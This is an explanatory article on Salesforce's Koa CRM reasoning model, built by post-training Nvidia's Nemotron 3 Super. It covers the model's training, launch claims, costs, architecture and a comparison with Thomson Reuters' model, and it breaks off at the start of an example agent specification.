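# Koa: Salesforce's CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia Nemotron

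## What is Koa, and what did Salesforce announce?

Koa is a language model for software agents that carry out sales, marketing and customer-support work. Salesforce, a business software company, made it by further training Nemotron 3 Super, a model that the chip maker Nvidia lets others download and adapt. The two companies announced Koa on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Salesforce was already using the model internally and starting pilots with selected customers. It expected to make Koa generally available in US regions in "Winter 2026". As of early December, it does not appear to have done so.

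*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. It has two versions, the September report (15 September) and the October report (9 October). They report results for different checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), and neither fully agrees with the launch announcement.

### One support request, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks in an online shop's chat where an order is and wants it sent to a new address. The shop keeps the order in its CRM (customer relationship management) system, software that stores records of a company's dealings with customers and prospects, such as sales deals and support cases. A human support worker would look up the order, check whether it had shipped, update the address and reply. An AI agent is a program that does this work by using a language model to choose each step in turn.

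The agent's software passes the model the shopper's message, the shop's instructions and a list of available functions. The model cannot open the CRM system itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a software function that gives the function's name and arguments. Here it might call a hypothetical get_order function with the order number as its argument. The software runs the function and returns the result, for example that the order is packed and leaves tomorrow. The model then writes another tool call, perhaps to update_shipping_address, with the order number and the new address. Once the system confirms the change, the model writes the reply to the shopper. If the shopper had left out the order number, the model should have asked for it first instead of writing a tool call.

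Even this short exchange can go wrong in several ways. The model might pick a function that changes the billing address, or pick the right function but fill in the old postcode. It might also tell the shopper that the address has changed without having made the call, and nobody would find out until the parcel went to the wrong address. Chen and colleagues describe the same risks in business software generally, where tools may overlap and a wrong action can alter live records. They trained Koa to do what the order request requires: route a request to the right action, call the right tool with valid arguments, and finish a task that takes several exchanges.

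Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building and running agents of this kind. Salesforce made it generally available on 29 October 2024, giving examples such as agents that resolve customer cases or qualify sales leads by working out whether a possible buyer is worth pursuing (Salesforce, 2024). The platform connects the agent to the company's data, applies its business rules and coordinates the actions. The model generates the text, including tool calls. Koa is one of several models available, and Agentforce can send different tasks to different models, according to Mint's *Salesforce launches Koa*.

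### From an open-weight model to Koa

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes answers, computer code or tool calls one fragment at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Nemotron 3 Super has about 120 billion weights. It is an open-weight model, so others can download the weights, run them and train them further under a licence. With a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the provider keeps the weights, and customers send text to its service and get text back.

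A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. For the order request, it might write that the parcel has not shipped and that the shop allows address changes until it does, and only then make the tool call. Writing these steps takes extra time and computing power, and it helps most when one step depends on the result of another.

Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, which gives it a general command of language. Any training after that is called post-training. Nvidia had already post-trained Nemotron 3 Super before releasing it, so Salesforce started with a model that could follow instructions and call tools. Salesforce measures its own contribution against the model as Nvidia released it.

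Two post-training methods matter for Koa. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to reproduce example responses. For the order request, an example would be a finished conversation with the correct tool calls. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike SFT, RL doesn't need a person or program to supply a good answer in advance, only a way to recognise one.

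### The claims at launch

Salesforce's launch release, *Announcing Koa*, presents the model as a way to help agents complete long workflows and choose the right tools. According to ITPro's *Salesforce teams up with Nvidia to launch Koa*, Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's president and chief platform and engineering officer, gave the example at a press briefing of an agent working out the next best step towards closing a deal.

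Salesforce calls Koa its "first CRM reasoning model", a claim about its own products rather than the whole industry. ServiceNow, a rival supplier of business software, had built a reasoning model with Nvidia the year before. *Your Service Teams Just Got a New Coworker* (Lee, 2025) describes that model, Apriel Nemotron 15B, as powering agents in IT, human resources and customer service. Koa is also not the only specialised model available to Salesforce. In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose customer-support agent runs on a proprietary model named Apex. In its results of 2 December, Salesforce counted Fin among its own agents.

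Salesforce says in the release that it trained Koa with "27 years of Salesforce CRM intelligence" and that it used no customer data. These statements are compatible because Salesforce constructed synthetic scenarios to resemble business work instead of taking them from customers' records. The 27 years refer to accumulated knowledge of how companies operate, which shaped the scenarios. ITPro's paraphrase, a dataset modelled on 27 years of "deployment data", suggests a closer link to actual records than Salesforce's wording does. The release and the October report also differ slightly. Salesforce told the press that the material consisted entirely of synthetic scenarios, while Chen and colleagues describe both public and synthetically generated data.

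The scenarios covered more than 14 industries, including manufacturing, financial services, healthcare and travel. Each one paired a persona (an invented person with particular traits) with specific tasks, and mapped the actions and tool calls an agent would need to complete them. The tasks included generating leads, qualifying opportunities (potential sales a company is already working on) and resolving support cases. Salesforce did not say how many scenarios there were or how they were divided among the industries, so it is hard to judge how deeply each industry was covered.

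The release lists both SFT and an RL technique called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The October report also differs on this more important point. Chen and colleagues write that they applied RL directly to the base model, and they describe SFT only as a preliminary study that led them to prefer RL.

The boldest claim in Salesforce's release is that Koa "matches or exceeds leading model performance on CRM actions with 3x fewer errors" on the company's own CRM Benchmark. The benchmark includes tasks such as updating an opportunity, routing a case to the right team and scheduling a follow-up. "3x fewer" usually means a third as many, so if another model made errors on 15 tasks in a hundred, Koa would make errors on five. But Salesforce did not name the leading models, define an error or publish the counts.

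The sentence also appears to contradict itself. If an error means a failed task, a model that only matches a rival's performance can't make a third as many errors. Either "errors" means something narrower than failed tasks, or the comparisons of errors and performance involve different models. The release doesn't include enough detail to tell which. In the October report, the deployed checkpoint of Koa beats the older GPT-4.1 on the main test of CRM agents but trails GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a more modest result than the launch wording suggests.

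Salesforce also says that it controls Koa's weights and carries out both post-training and inference (running the finished model) within its own "trust boundary", meaning the infrastructure that Salesforce runs and secures. When an agent uses Koa to handle the order request, then, the shopper's name and address do not go to an outside model provider. In the same release, Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told customers that Koa runs inside "your trust boundary". It is more exact to call the boundary Salesforce's, because the data stay with Salesforce, which already hosts the customer's CRM records, rather than on machines that the customer runs.

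For organisations that need a model on their own machines, Salesforce and Nvidia also announced that they would bring post-trained Nvidia models to Missionforce, Salesforce's business for government and regulated industries, including on networks with no connection to the outside world. The companies followed on 1 December with Missionforce Foundry, a platform where agencies can train models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, according to Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026). These models may come from the same Nemotron family as Koa, but the launch release does not include Koa itself in the Missionforce offering.

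### What "in-house" means here

Koa is Salesforce's in-house model in a limited sense. Salesforce's researchers designed the training tasks, chose how to score them and ran the post-training, and the company runs the finished model. Nordqvist (2026), in *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron*, calls it a model that Salesforce "hosts and controls", which is probably the best short description. Mint describes Salesforce as owning the weights, but Salesforce itself says "controls", which is the safer word because Koa is derived from weights that Nvidia licenses to others.

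Nvidia designed the underlying model, trained it on text and gave it its initial post-training. Salesforce lists three Nvidia tools, NeMo RL, NeMo Gym and NeMo AutoModel, as the software for its own stage of the work. During training, a smaller Nemotron model simulated the customers in Koa's practice sessions. Chen and colleagues say they trained Koa "in partnership with NVIDIA".

LeMagIT's *Koa* (2026) reports that the Salesforce AI Research team worked with relatively limited means, which fits this division of labour. According to the October report, the RL runs used five machines with 40 Nvidia B200 chips in all, eight of which served the smaller helper model. Training a model of 120 billion weights from scratch would have been a far larger undertaking.

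Jayesh Govindarajan, a Salesforce AI executive and one of the report's authors, told TechCrunch that the company had always relied on the makers of frontier models for reasoning "until now", a remark repeated in Asianet Newsable's *Salesforce Unveils Koa AI Model With NVIDIA To Power Agentforce*. Salesforce does now run the model and decide how to train it next, but the remark is less accurate about where the ability to reason came from, since Nemotron 3 Super was a reasoning model before Salesforce began work on it.

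## Why did Salesforce build a model when it already offered others?

Before Koa, Salesforce paid outside providers for the model that did Agentforce's reasoning and trained its own models only for narrower jobs. Koa gives the company a reasoning model that no outside provider can reprice or retire. It is harder to tell whether Koa also saves money, because Salesforce does not appear to have published what the model costs to train or run.

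### From one rented model to several small ones

In early 2025 Agentforce ran entirely on one outside supplier's model. Jayesh Govindarajan describes that period in Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* (2026), published ten weeks before Koa's launch. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so Salesforce's bill rose as use grew. The company could have passed the cost on to its customers, but Govindarajan writes that this would have delayed the problem by a year at most.

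The rented model did every job in a conversation, from working out what the user wanted to checking its own answer. Govindarajan is most specific about its weakness at routing, which means deciding which part of an agent should handle a message. For the shopper in the earlier example, the router chooses between orders and refunds. This is closer to sorting than to planning, but the general model used reasoning for it and took around 1,446 milliseconds.

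Salesforce gave the routing job to HyperClassifier, which its engineers made by further training gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each topic has its own single token, so the model writes only one token per message. According to the July account, HyperClassifier sorts a message into one of up to 200 topics in about 26 milliseconds, roughly 55 times faster than the general model. Because every message is routed, a shopper who sends six messages would wait about eight and a half seconds less in total. Salesforce also reports that accuracy on safety topics rose from 95% to 99%, and that drift, the tendency to go off topic in a long conversation, fell from about 20% to 10%.

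The exact speed-up is uncertain. A table in the same July account gives about 50 milliseconds against roughly a second, a factor of 20, while Pentyala and Zhu put it at 30 in *Solving Real-Time AI Classification for Agentforce*. The measurements may come from different versions or conditions, but the gain looks large on either figure. Any gain in accuracy is less certain, because Salesforce said in a separate account only that HyperClassifier matched larger models.

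By July, Salesforce had also trained small models to detect attacks hidden in messages, screen replies for harmful content, check finished answers and rank search results. Its researchers had worked on tool calls too, and their xLAM models are "large action models", which specialise in taking actions through software. Koa's authors include people who had already built parts of what it needed. Akshara Prabhakar, one of the lead authors, was first author of the paper on APIGen-MT, a method for generating practice conversations between a simulated person and an agent. Pentyala and Zhu had written about HyperClassifier.

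Salesforce built Koa to reason through tasks with several steps. Agentforce still used a frontier model, one of the most capable general models on the market, for that work, and none of the small models in the July account had taken it over.

### What Salesforce gains from owning the model

Govindarajan's main argument in July was about control. With a rented model, the provider determines how fast it responds, when a new version arrives and how its safety rules work. Salesforce had already dealt with the problem of speed. According to its account of reducing delays, it moved to Scale Tier, a premium OpenAI service, to keep responses fast as Agentforce grew. It could not change OpenAI's model to make it faster.

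Owning the weights also lets a company change where a model runs. Salesforce moved its search-ranking model from another host to Amazon's Bedrock service without interrupting service for customers, according to the July account. Chen and colleagues similarly argue for open-weight models in general, saying that businesses often need more control over deployment, customisation, governance and cost than one outside provider allows.

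Cost and delay matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent calls the model repeatedly to complete one task. Even the simple address change takes at least three calls. Each call normally includes the instructions and the conversation so far, so the model processes much of the same text every time. Saving one second per call saves 20 seconds in a workflow with 20 calls.

The sums could be considerable. CX Today's *Salesforce Reframes AI Model Competition Around Enterprise Work and Agents* quotes Marc Benioff as saying that Salesforce had used 19 trillion tokens with models from its partners and others. If the average price were $1 per million tokens, that would cost $19 million, and at $5 it would cost $95 million. Salesforce's real prices are private, so these figures are only rough illustrations. Running Koa costs money too, because Salesforce must pay for enough computing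 capacity to handle busy periods, even if some of it is idle at other times.

Salesforce claimed in July that the smaller models saved money but gave no dollar figures. Constellation Research's *Rightsizing open models may cut your AI inference spend* endorses the approach, arguing that companies don't need an expensive model to reason over every step and that plenty of cheaper ones are good enough. This opinion is independent but relies on Salesforce's own account of the results. The analyst leaves open how the trend will affect Anthropic's and OpenAI's pricing power.

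Having its own model should help Salesforce negotiate with the suppliers of the other models it offers. It could already switch between suppliers, but only at prices they set. With Koa, it has less reason to pay a supplier much more for a routine CRM step than the step would cost on its own machines. But the threat to switch is credible only for work where Koa performs close enough to the rented models.

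Benioff gave a different reason at the launch. He said that Salesforce's most valuable creation was its "accumulated knowledge of how enterprise business actually works", rather than its platform, and that Koa put this knowledge into the model itself (Salesforce's launch release). Salesforce's executives had previously put less emphasis on the model. Silvio Savarese, the company's chief scientist and one of Koa's authors, had told Computer Weekly that the value for businesses lay in the agent rather than the model underneath (*Salesforce shifts focus from AI models to agentic AI*). Benioff had also described outside models as the bottom layer of Salesforce's technology.

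Salesforce can train a model on knowledge of business processes, but it can also write that knowledge into an agent's instructions and rules, where any model can use it. The October report has some evidence of how much training adds. Training on tasks built from Salesforce's own agent specifications raised the share of fully correct tool calls on a human-labelled test from 82.5% to 84.2%, before the company compressed the model for deployment. The gain is small for what Benioff calls the company's most valuable asset.

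### The risk of falling behind

Frontier models improve quickly, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, before Koa launched. Astra came out on 3 September, 12 days before Dreamforce, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law*. The newest OpenAI model in the October report's comparisons is GPT-5.5, so customers can't rely on those results alone to choose between Koa and the latest rented model.

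Salesforce also has to keep Koa current. When Nvidia releases a better Nemotron model, Salesforce can't simply transfer what Koa has learned to it, so it must repeat the training and testing or stay with the older model. A company that rents a model gets the supplier's improvements without doing any training, although it still needs to check that its agents work with the new version.

Much of the method should carry over to a new model. Chen and colleagues developed their training recipe on a Nemotron model with about 30 billion weights before applying it to the much larger model that became Koa. The practice tasks and scoring rules aren't specific to one model either. Retraining should be much cheaper than starting the project again, though people would still have to update the tasks and check the new model for errors.

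Goldstuck (2026), in *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM into Koa*, argues that specialisation gives Salesforce more control over cost, deployment and data, even if Koa doesn't win every general test. This argument is reasonable for frequent, predictable work but weaker for unusual requests, where a mistake may cost a customer far more than the tokens saved.

### What Thomson Reuters spent on the same approach

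Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, has published more about its costs. On 24 August 2026, three weeks before Koa's launch, it announced a model called Thomson for legal and other professional work. Like Koa, Thomson was built on another company's open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Thomson Reuters (2026) put its investment at $40 million, covering staff and computing.

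Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, estimate that the final training run for the larger of the model's two versions cost under $450,000 in computing, or about 1% of the total. Most of the money went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. The technical team had at most three dozen people and access to 368 Nvidia B200 chips, roughly nine times as many chips as Salesforce used for Koa's RL runs. Work with the Qwen model took three months from the first experiments, although Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, reports that the company spent the $40 million over two years.

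Once a company has the staff, data and software, another training run may be fairly cheap, but getting to that point is expensive. A company with a small token bill would find it hard to recover a $40 million investment. At Salesforce's scale of trillions of tokens, the investment is easier to justify, though the comparison is only approximate because the two companies' projects differ.

The table gives some of the percentage scores that Chen, Parker and colleagues report for the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall average among the models they compared.

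| Test | Qwen base | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |

The overall gain of 5.5 points is a plain average of 24 tests, and about a third of it comes from one test, political neutrality, where Thomson improved by nearly 46 points. The legal average is a better guide to how the training helped the company's main business. It rose by about five points, to the level of Claude Opus 4.8, and the gain on legal agent tasks was much larger.

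The extra training made the model worse in some other areas. Chen, Parker and colleagues call coding the only area with mild forgetting, the loss of ability a model had before further training. But their results also show a fall of more than six points on robustness, which they group with safety and values. A company that adapts an open-weight model therefore has to test more than the work it trained for, since customers may depend on abilities that the training weakened.

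Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison with more than 3,000 conversations, in which experts preferred its system to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But its system had access to licensed legal and news databases, while the others had only the web. Its lead was clear on legal questions and much less consistent on general ones. The result is good evidence for the model and databases together, but it doesn't show how much of the lead came from training the model and how much came from owning Westlaw, the company's legal database.

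There is little independent evidence for the results. Gillin reported at the launch that they had not yet been extensively validated by outsiders. In October, Vernier (2026), in *Thomson Reuters entraîne sa propre IA juridique*, relayed Thomson Reuters' claim to lead rivals by almost 20 points on the accuracy of legal citations, and noted that the figures were the company's own. In an interview for Exame's *Thomson Reuters investe US$ 40 milhões e lança modelo próprio de IA* (2026), Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, declined to guarantee that Thomson makes fewer mistakes than a general model.

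Competition arrived within weeks, when OpenAI introduced Astra for Law on 17 September. It combines GPT-6 Astra with legal settings, tools and a large legal search index. OpenAI said Astra for Law passed the overall correctness check 54% of the time on 200 legal research questions, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search alone, Business Standard reports. A frontier lab can thus add a great deal of specialist ability to a general model by giving it better sources and tools, and could do something similar for CRM.

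Thomson Reuters trained on proprietary legal material that competitors can't easily copy, and it has used less than 10% of its content so far. Salesforce has a weaker defence against competitors, if any, because it trained Koa on public and synthetic data. Its knowledge of CRM work may have improved the synthetic scenarios, but a competitor with experienced sales and support staff could write similar ones.

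### Why Salesforce kept its suppliers

Thomson Reuters is using its own model, Thomson, first to review large sets of documents in CoCounsel Legal, its AI assistant. Hron told Exame that outside models would continue to run most of the product. Salesforce has made a similar choice with Agentforce, which offers Koa alongside models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and those available through Amazon's Bedrock.

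According to AI Platforms Atlas, Salesforce expanded its partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in October 2025, during the year before Koa. Anthropic's Claude became the first outside model to run fully within Salesforce's trust boundary. Since Claude could already keep customer data inside that boundary, data protection alone can't explain why Salesforce needed Koa, which also gives the company control of the model's weights.

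Salesforce announced more work with Anthropic around the time it launched Koa. Asianet Newsable reports that Claudeforce brings Claude into Salesforce's workflows. AIforce lets people and agents use Salesforce from other services, including Claude and the workplace chat service Slack. In Goldstuck's example, an employee asks Claude to update a customer record without opening Salesforce. The request still has to follow the permissions and business rules the employer has set in Salesforce.

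This is a concession for a company that has long wanted people to work in its own interface. The Next Web's *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products* argues that the alternative was worse, because Salesforce risks being left out if salespeople start the day in a chat window anyway. By connecting its software to Claude, Salesforce can remain the place where companies keep and change their records. Anthropic benefits too, because Claude is more useful when it can work with a company's customer information.

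The partnerships also serve customers whose needs Koa doesn't meet. Some will want the strongest general model for difficult or unusual work, and others may already have chosen a supplier. Koa is still in pilots, so Salesforce needs outside models to run its business. Even if Koa succeeds, it would replace them only for work where its lower cost or specialist training makes up for its weaker general ability.

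## What does Koa take from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super?

Any saving Salesforce makes by running Koa depends heavily on Nvidia's design. Salesforce changed the model's weights but not its architecture, so Koa does about as much computation per token as Nemotron 3 Super.

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super on 11 March 2026, six months before Koa's launch. According to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model has 120.6 billion weights but uses 12.7 billion of them for any one token. Its context length, the amount of text it can handle at once, is up to 1 million tokens. The default in Nvidia's model card is 256K, and Chen and colleagues also ran Koa with up to 256K. That is close to 200,000 English words, enough for a very long customer history. The model reads and writes only text, so an agent that had to judge a photo of a damaged parcel would need another model.

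The model is released under the Nvidia Nemotron Open Model License, and the card describes it as ready for commercial use. MindStudio's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B*, a vendor's page that summarises users' discussions, reports complaints about restrictive clauses in the first version of the licence, which Nvidia changed shortly after release. This is a weak source, but the licence terms matter to a company like Salesforce, which could hardly build a product on weights it might lose the right to use.

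Nvidia published weights from two points in training. The version it labels "Base" has had only the initial training on text, but Chen and colleagues use "base" for the finished, post-trained version that Salesforce started from.

### How the model uses a tenth of its weights

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and Nemotron 3 Super has 88 of them. The token travels as a list of 4,096 numbers, which each layer updates. In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts layer instead divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses a few of them at a time. Each such layer in Nemotron 3 Super has 512 experts. When the word "address" in the shopper's message reaches one, the following happens:

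1. A small router scores all 512 experts for this token and selects 22.
2. The layer compresses the token's list from 4,096 numbers to 1,024.
3. Each of the 22 selected experts computes a result from the compressed list. The other 490 do nothing.
4. The layer combines the 22 results and expands them back to 4,096 numbers.
5. A shared expert, which processes every token at full size, adds its own result.

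The name "expert" is a little misleading, because the router learns during training which blocks to use, and the division need not match human subjects such as refunds or deliveries. This router is separate from the one in Agentforce that sends a message to the right part of an agent.

According to the model's published dimensions, each expert has two tables of 1,024 by 2,688 weights, or about 5.5 million weights. The 512 experts in one layer therefore hold 2.8 billion weights, but a token uses only 121 million of them, plus the shared expert's weights.

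The compression in the second step, called LatentMoE, is Nvidia's own addition. It shrinks each expert to a quarter of its usual size, which lets Nvidia include four times as many experts and use four times as many per token with about the same compute. A conventional layer with the same compute budget would have 128 experts and use five or six per token. Nvidia's engineers argue that having more possible combinations of experts improves quality, but warn that quality collapses if the compression goes too far.

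### Why it combines Mamba layers with attention

The model writes each token using information from the earlier ones. An attention layer stores an entry for every earlier token and compares the current token with all of them. This makes it good at finding an exact detail, such as a postcode from forty messages ago. But the store grows with every token, and so does the work of searching it.

A Mamba-2 layer keeps a fixed-size summary instead. It updates the summary with each new token and doesn't store the token itself, so processing the thousandth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. But a fixed-size summary can lose details. Nvidia therefore built most of the stack from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers and added a few attention layers, which it calls "anchors", to connect distant parts of the text. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper on the whole model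 family, gives the same reason for using so few attention layers.

How much memory Mamba-2 saves depends on the length of the conversation. By the published dimensions, an attention layer in Nemotron 3 Super stores 512 numbers per token, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a summary of about 1.05 million numbers however long the text is. Both store the same amount at 2,048 tokens, so Mamba-2 saves no memory in conversations shorter than that. The attention layer stores about ten times as much at 20,000 tokens and 128 times as much at 256K. An agent's text gets long quickly because the results of its tool calls add up.

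### What this saves an agent that makes 20 calls

According to VentureBeat, systems with several cooperating agents can produce up to 15 times as much output as a standard chat. A workflow of 20 calls that each read 8,000 tokens and write 500 would process 170,000 tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so Nemotron 3 Super would need about 4.3 quadrillion operations. A dense model with 120.6 billion weights would need about 41 quadrillion, or 9.5 times as many. Software that reuses its work on text repeated between calls would reduce both figures.

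Salesforce's bill would not fall by the same factor. All the weights must sit in the chips' memory even though each token uses few of them. They take up about 121 gigabytes in FP8, the 8-bit number format in which Salesforce runs Koa. Chips also spend much of their time reading weights from memory, and a server that handles many tokens at once soon needs most of the experts. If 64 tokens chose their experts independently, they would together use about 94% of the experts in a layer. Tokens that use the same expert can share a single read of its weights, so keeping the chips busy lowers the cost per token.

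Nvidia compared the finished model's speed with that of two open-weight models of similar total size. Nemotron 3 Super produced up to 2.2 times as much text per second as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and up to 7.5 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. The Qwen model has only about 10 billion active weights, so their number can't explain that gap. The Mamba layers probably explain some of it, but Nvidia also ran the Qwen model in a 16-bit format, which is slower than the smaller formats. The test used 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, whereas an agent usually reads a lot and writes a short tool call. Koa's speed advantage in such work could be much smaller.

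Another feature, multi-token prediction, speeds up text generation. An extra part of the model drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the draft in one pass. In Nvidia's tests with seven-token drafts, the main model accepted an average of 3.45 tokens per check. Nvidia had to retrain the drafting part after RL because the rest of the model had changed. Salesforce's own RL changed the model again, and the company doesn't appear to have said whether it retrained that part for Koa.

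Salesforce could also have chosen a larger Nemotron model. Nvidia's June report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes one with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active. That model would need over four times as much computation per token as Super, and it arrived only three months before Koa's launch.

### Nvidia's earlier training for tool use

Koa's general knowledge comes mainly from the 25 trillion tokens Nvidia first used to train Nemotron 3 Super. The first 20 trillion covered a broad range of text, and the last 5 trillion came mostly from higher-quality sources. The data from this first stage ends in June 2025, although the data for later training extends to February 2026. An agent using Koa would need to look up a product launched last summer.

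Nvidia then trained the model with SFT on more than 7 million examples, including 279,116 customer-service conversations across 838 subject areas. It had used 15,588 conversations in five areas for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. To write the new conversations, other language models invented a business area, its service policies and its tools, then created customers with particular backgrounds and requests. Models played the agent, the customer and the software 16 times for each situation. A judge model selected the successful attempts, and Nvidia dropped any situation in which all 16 had succeeded or all had failed.

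Salesforce later gave Koa similar training. Nvidia also generated 1.5 million general examples of tool use. Some of the tools in these examples came from Salesforce's xLAM project, so Salesforce contributed indirectly to the model it later adapted.

Nvidia then trained the model with GRPO, the RL method Salesforce also chose for Koa. At each step, Nvidia took 256 tasks, had the model attempt each one 16 times, and adjusted the weights according to the scores. The tasks came from 21 practice environments covering mathematics, code, safety and several kinds of tool use, including conversations with simulated customers. Nvidia reports more than 1.2 million rollouts, or complete attempts, on its developer blog. Two further stages trained the model on software engineering and on people's preferences between answers.

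Nvidia used PivotRL to reduce the compute needed to train on long tasks. Playing out a whole conversation for every update takes a lot of compute, while SFT takes little but can damage the model's other abilities. PivotRL starts with conversations recorded from a stronger model and finds the turns where the next action of the model in training is uncertain. In the order request, this might be the choice between asking for the order number and searching by email address. Training then concentrates on those turns and rewards actions similar to the recorded ones, even if the wording differs.

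Nvidia's training left room for improvement, since the finished model failed about two in five tasks on a public customer-service test. Nvidia also found that training in all the environments together gave steady gains, while training in just one caused severe losses on other tests. Chen and colleagues describe the deployed Koa as a "single-environment RL checkpoint" taken at step 100, so Koa carries the same risk, although a short run may do less damage than a long one.

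### What Salesforce kept and what it changed

| Part of the model | What Nvidia supplied | What Salesforce did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 88 layers with Mamba-2, attention and experts | Kept it |
| General knowledge | Initial training on 25 trillion tokens | Added no comparable training |
| Reasoning | Full, low-effort and off modes | Trained and tested Koa with reasoning on |
| Tool use | SFT and RL in many subject areas | Added two RL stages, the second on its own agent specifications |
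| Number format | 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions | Trained in 16 bits and compressed the result to 8 |

With Nemotron 3 Super, a developer can switch reasoning off, ask for less of it or limit its length, which affects both speed and cost. A simple address change might not need any reasoning, while a disputed refund probably would. Nvidia created the "off" mode partly by deleting the reasoning from 3% of the SFT examples. Chen and colleagues ran Koa in its thinking mode throughout, so their results don't show how well the other modes work after Salesforce's training.

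### Nvidia's software and engineering help

The three Nvidia tools named in the Salesforce release are NeMo RL, NeMo Gym and NeMo AutoModel. NeMo RL controls the RL training and updates the weights, and NeMo Gym runs the practice tasks and returns the scores. Nvidia had used both on Nemotron 3 Super and made most of its practice environments public, which gave Salesforce a working system to build on. NeMo AutoModel is for fine-tuning, and in the October report it appears only in the preliminary SFT study, which used 32 Nvidia H200 chips. Chen and colleagues also used Nvidia's ModelOpt to compress Koa.

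It is harder to establish what Nvidia's engineers did. The October report lists all 26 authors under Salesforce's name and acknowledges Nvidia in a single sentence. The launch release describes a "deep technical collaboration". Asianet Newsable reports that the two companies created the synthetic scenarios together, which the release does not claim. By contrast, ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that Salesforce could fine-tune the model independently. The accounts are compatible if "independently" means that Salesforce needed no permission for each change. Nvidia clearly helped, but neither company seems to have published how many of its people worked on Koa or for how long.

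### From Nemotron 3 Nano to Koa

In September 2024, Salesforce and Nvidia announced a partnership on AI agents that included Nvidia's NeMo software for customising models, according to Business Wire. On 16 March 2026, five days after the release of Nemotron 3 Super, Salesforce (2026) announced that the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano was available in Agentforce. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the model's size as 31.6 billion weights, with 3.2 billion active.

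In March, Salesforce gave reasons for offering Nemotron in Agentforce that it would later repeat for Koa, including lower computing costs in workflows with many steps. It also stressed that regulated customers could run Nemotron models on their own premises or in a tightly controlled private cloud. Martin's *NVIDIA Nemotron Is Now Available in Agentforce* reads the announcement as an attempt to reassure industries such as healthcare and finance, where an agent's mistakes can do serious harm. Salesforce hosts Koa itself, so customers cannot choose where to run it.

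Salesforce had offered its customers Nvidia's Nano model, but for Koa it trained Nemotron 3 Super further and took responsibility for the result. In between, it tried out Koa's RL recipe on Nano. Unless Nvidia gave Salesforce's researchers early access, they can't have started on Super before March, about six months before the launch.

### Why Nvidia gives the model away

Nvidia makes money when companies use its chips, and it describes Nemotron in the model card as "designed and optimized" for them. Salesforce trained Koa on Nvidia chips, and serving a popular model takes many more. In its announcement of the NeMo tools, Nvidia invites developers to specialise a Nemotron model for their field, as Salesforce did with Koa.

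The software gives customers a reason to stay with Nvidia, because a company that has built its practice tasks in NeMo Gym and trained its staff on NeMo would have to redo some of that work if it switched to another supplier's system. Roche (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands AI Ecosystem with Major Partnerships at GTC 2026*, describes the March deals with Salesforce and others as part of an effort to become more than a chip provider. Constellation Research (2026), in *Nvidia GTC 2026*, expects Nvidia to become "the operating system for AI workloads". But the software ties customers to Nvidia only partly. Salesforce has the weights and ran Koa in its tests with vLLM, an open-source program not made by Nvidia.

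Open models may also give Nvidia a wider range of buyers. If every business rented closed models, demand for chips would depend on a few large providers, some of which, such as Google, design their own chips. At Dreamforce, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models had grown from around 30% of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70%, ETV Bharat reports. It is unclear what the percentages measure, and Huang has a commercial interest in the growth of open models.

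Salesforce is one of several organisations adapting Nemotron 3 Super. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version trained further on material that includes Welsh legislation, proceedings of the Welsh parliament and 20,000 chats in Welsh. Nvidia paid for the initial training once, and each adaptation can increase demand for its chips without Nvidia having to pay for another specialised model.

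## How were the training tasks made without customer records?

Nvidia had trained Nemotron 3 Super on customer-service conversations set in businesses that language models made up. Salesforce also used simulated customers, but it based the businesses on the specifications that configure AI agents on its platform. A specification lists an agent's tools and rules but not anyone's orders or address, so Salesforce could build practice conversations from it without opening customers' records.

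### What an agent specification contains

Agent Script is Salesforce's language for these specifications. According to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script*, an author can write the script by hand, edit it as blocks on a screen, or describe the agent in a chat and let Agentforce write it. Here is an invented specification for the online shop in the earlier example. It leaves out some necessary parts, such as the lines that offer each action to the model as a tool.

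```
start_agent router:
    reasoning:
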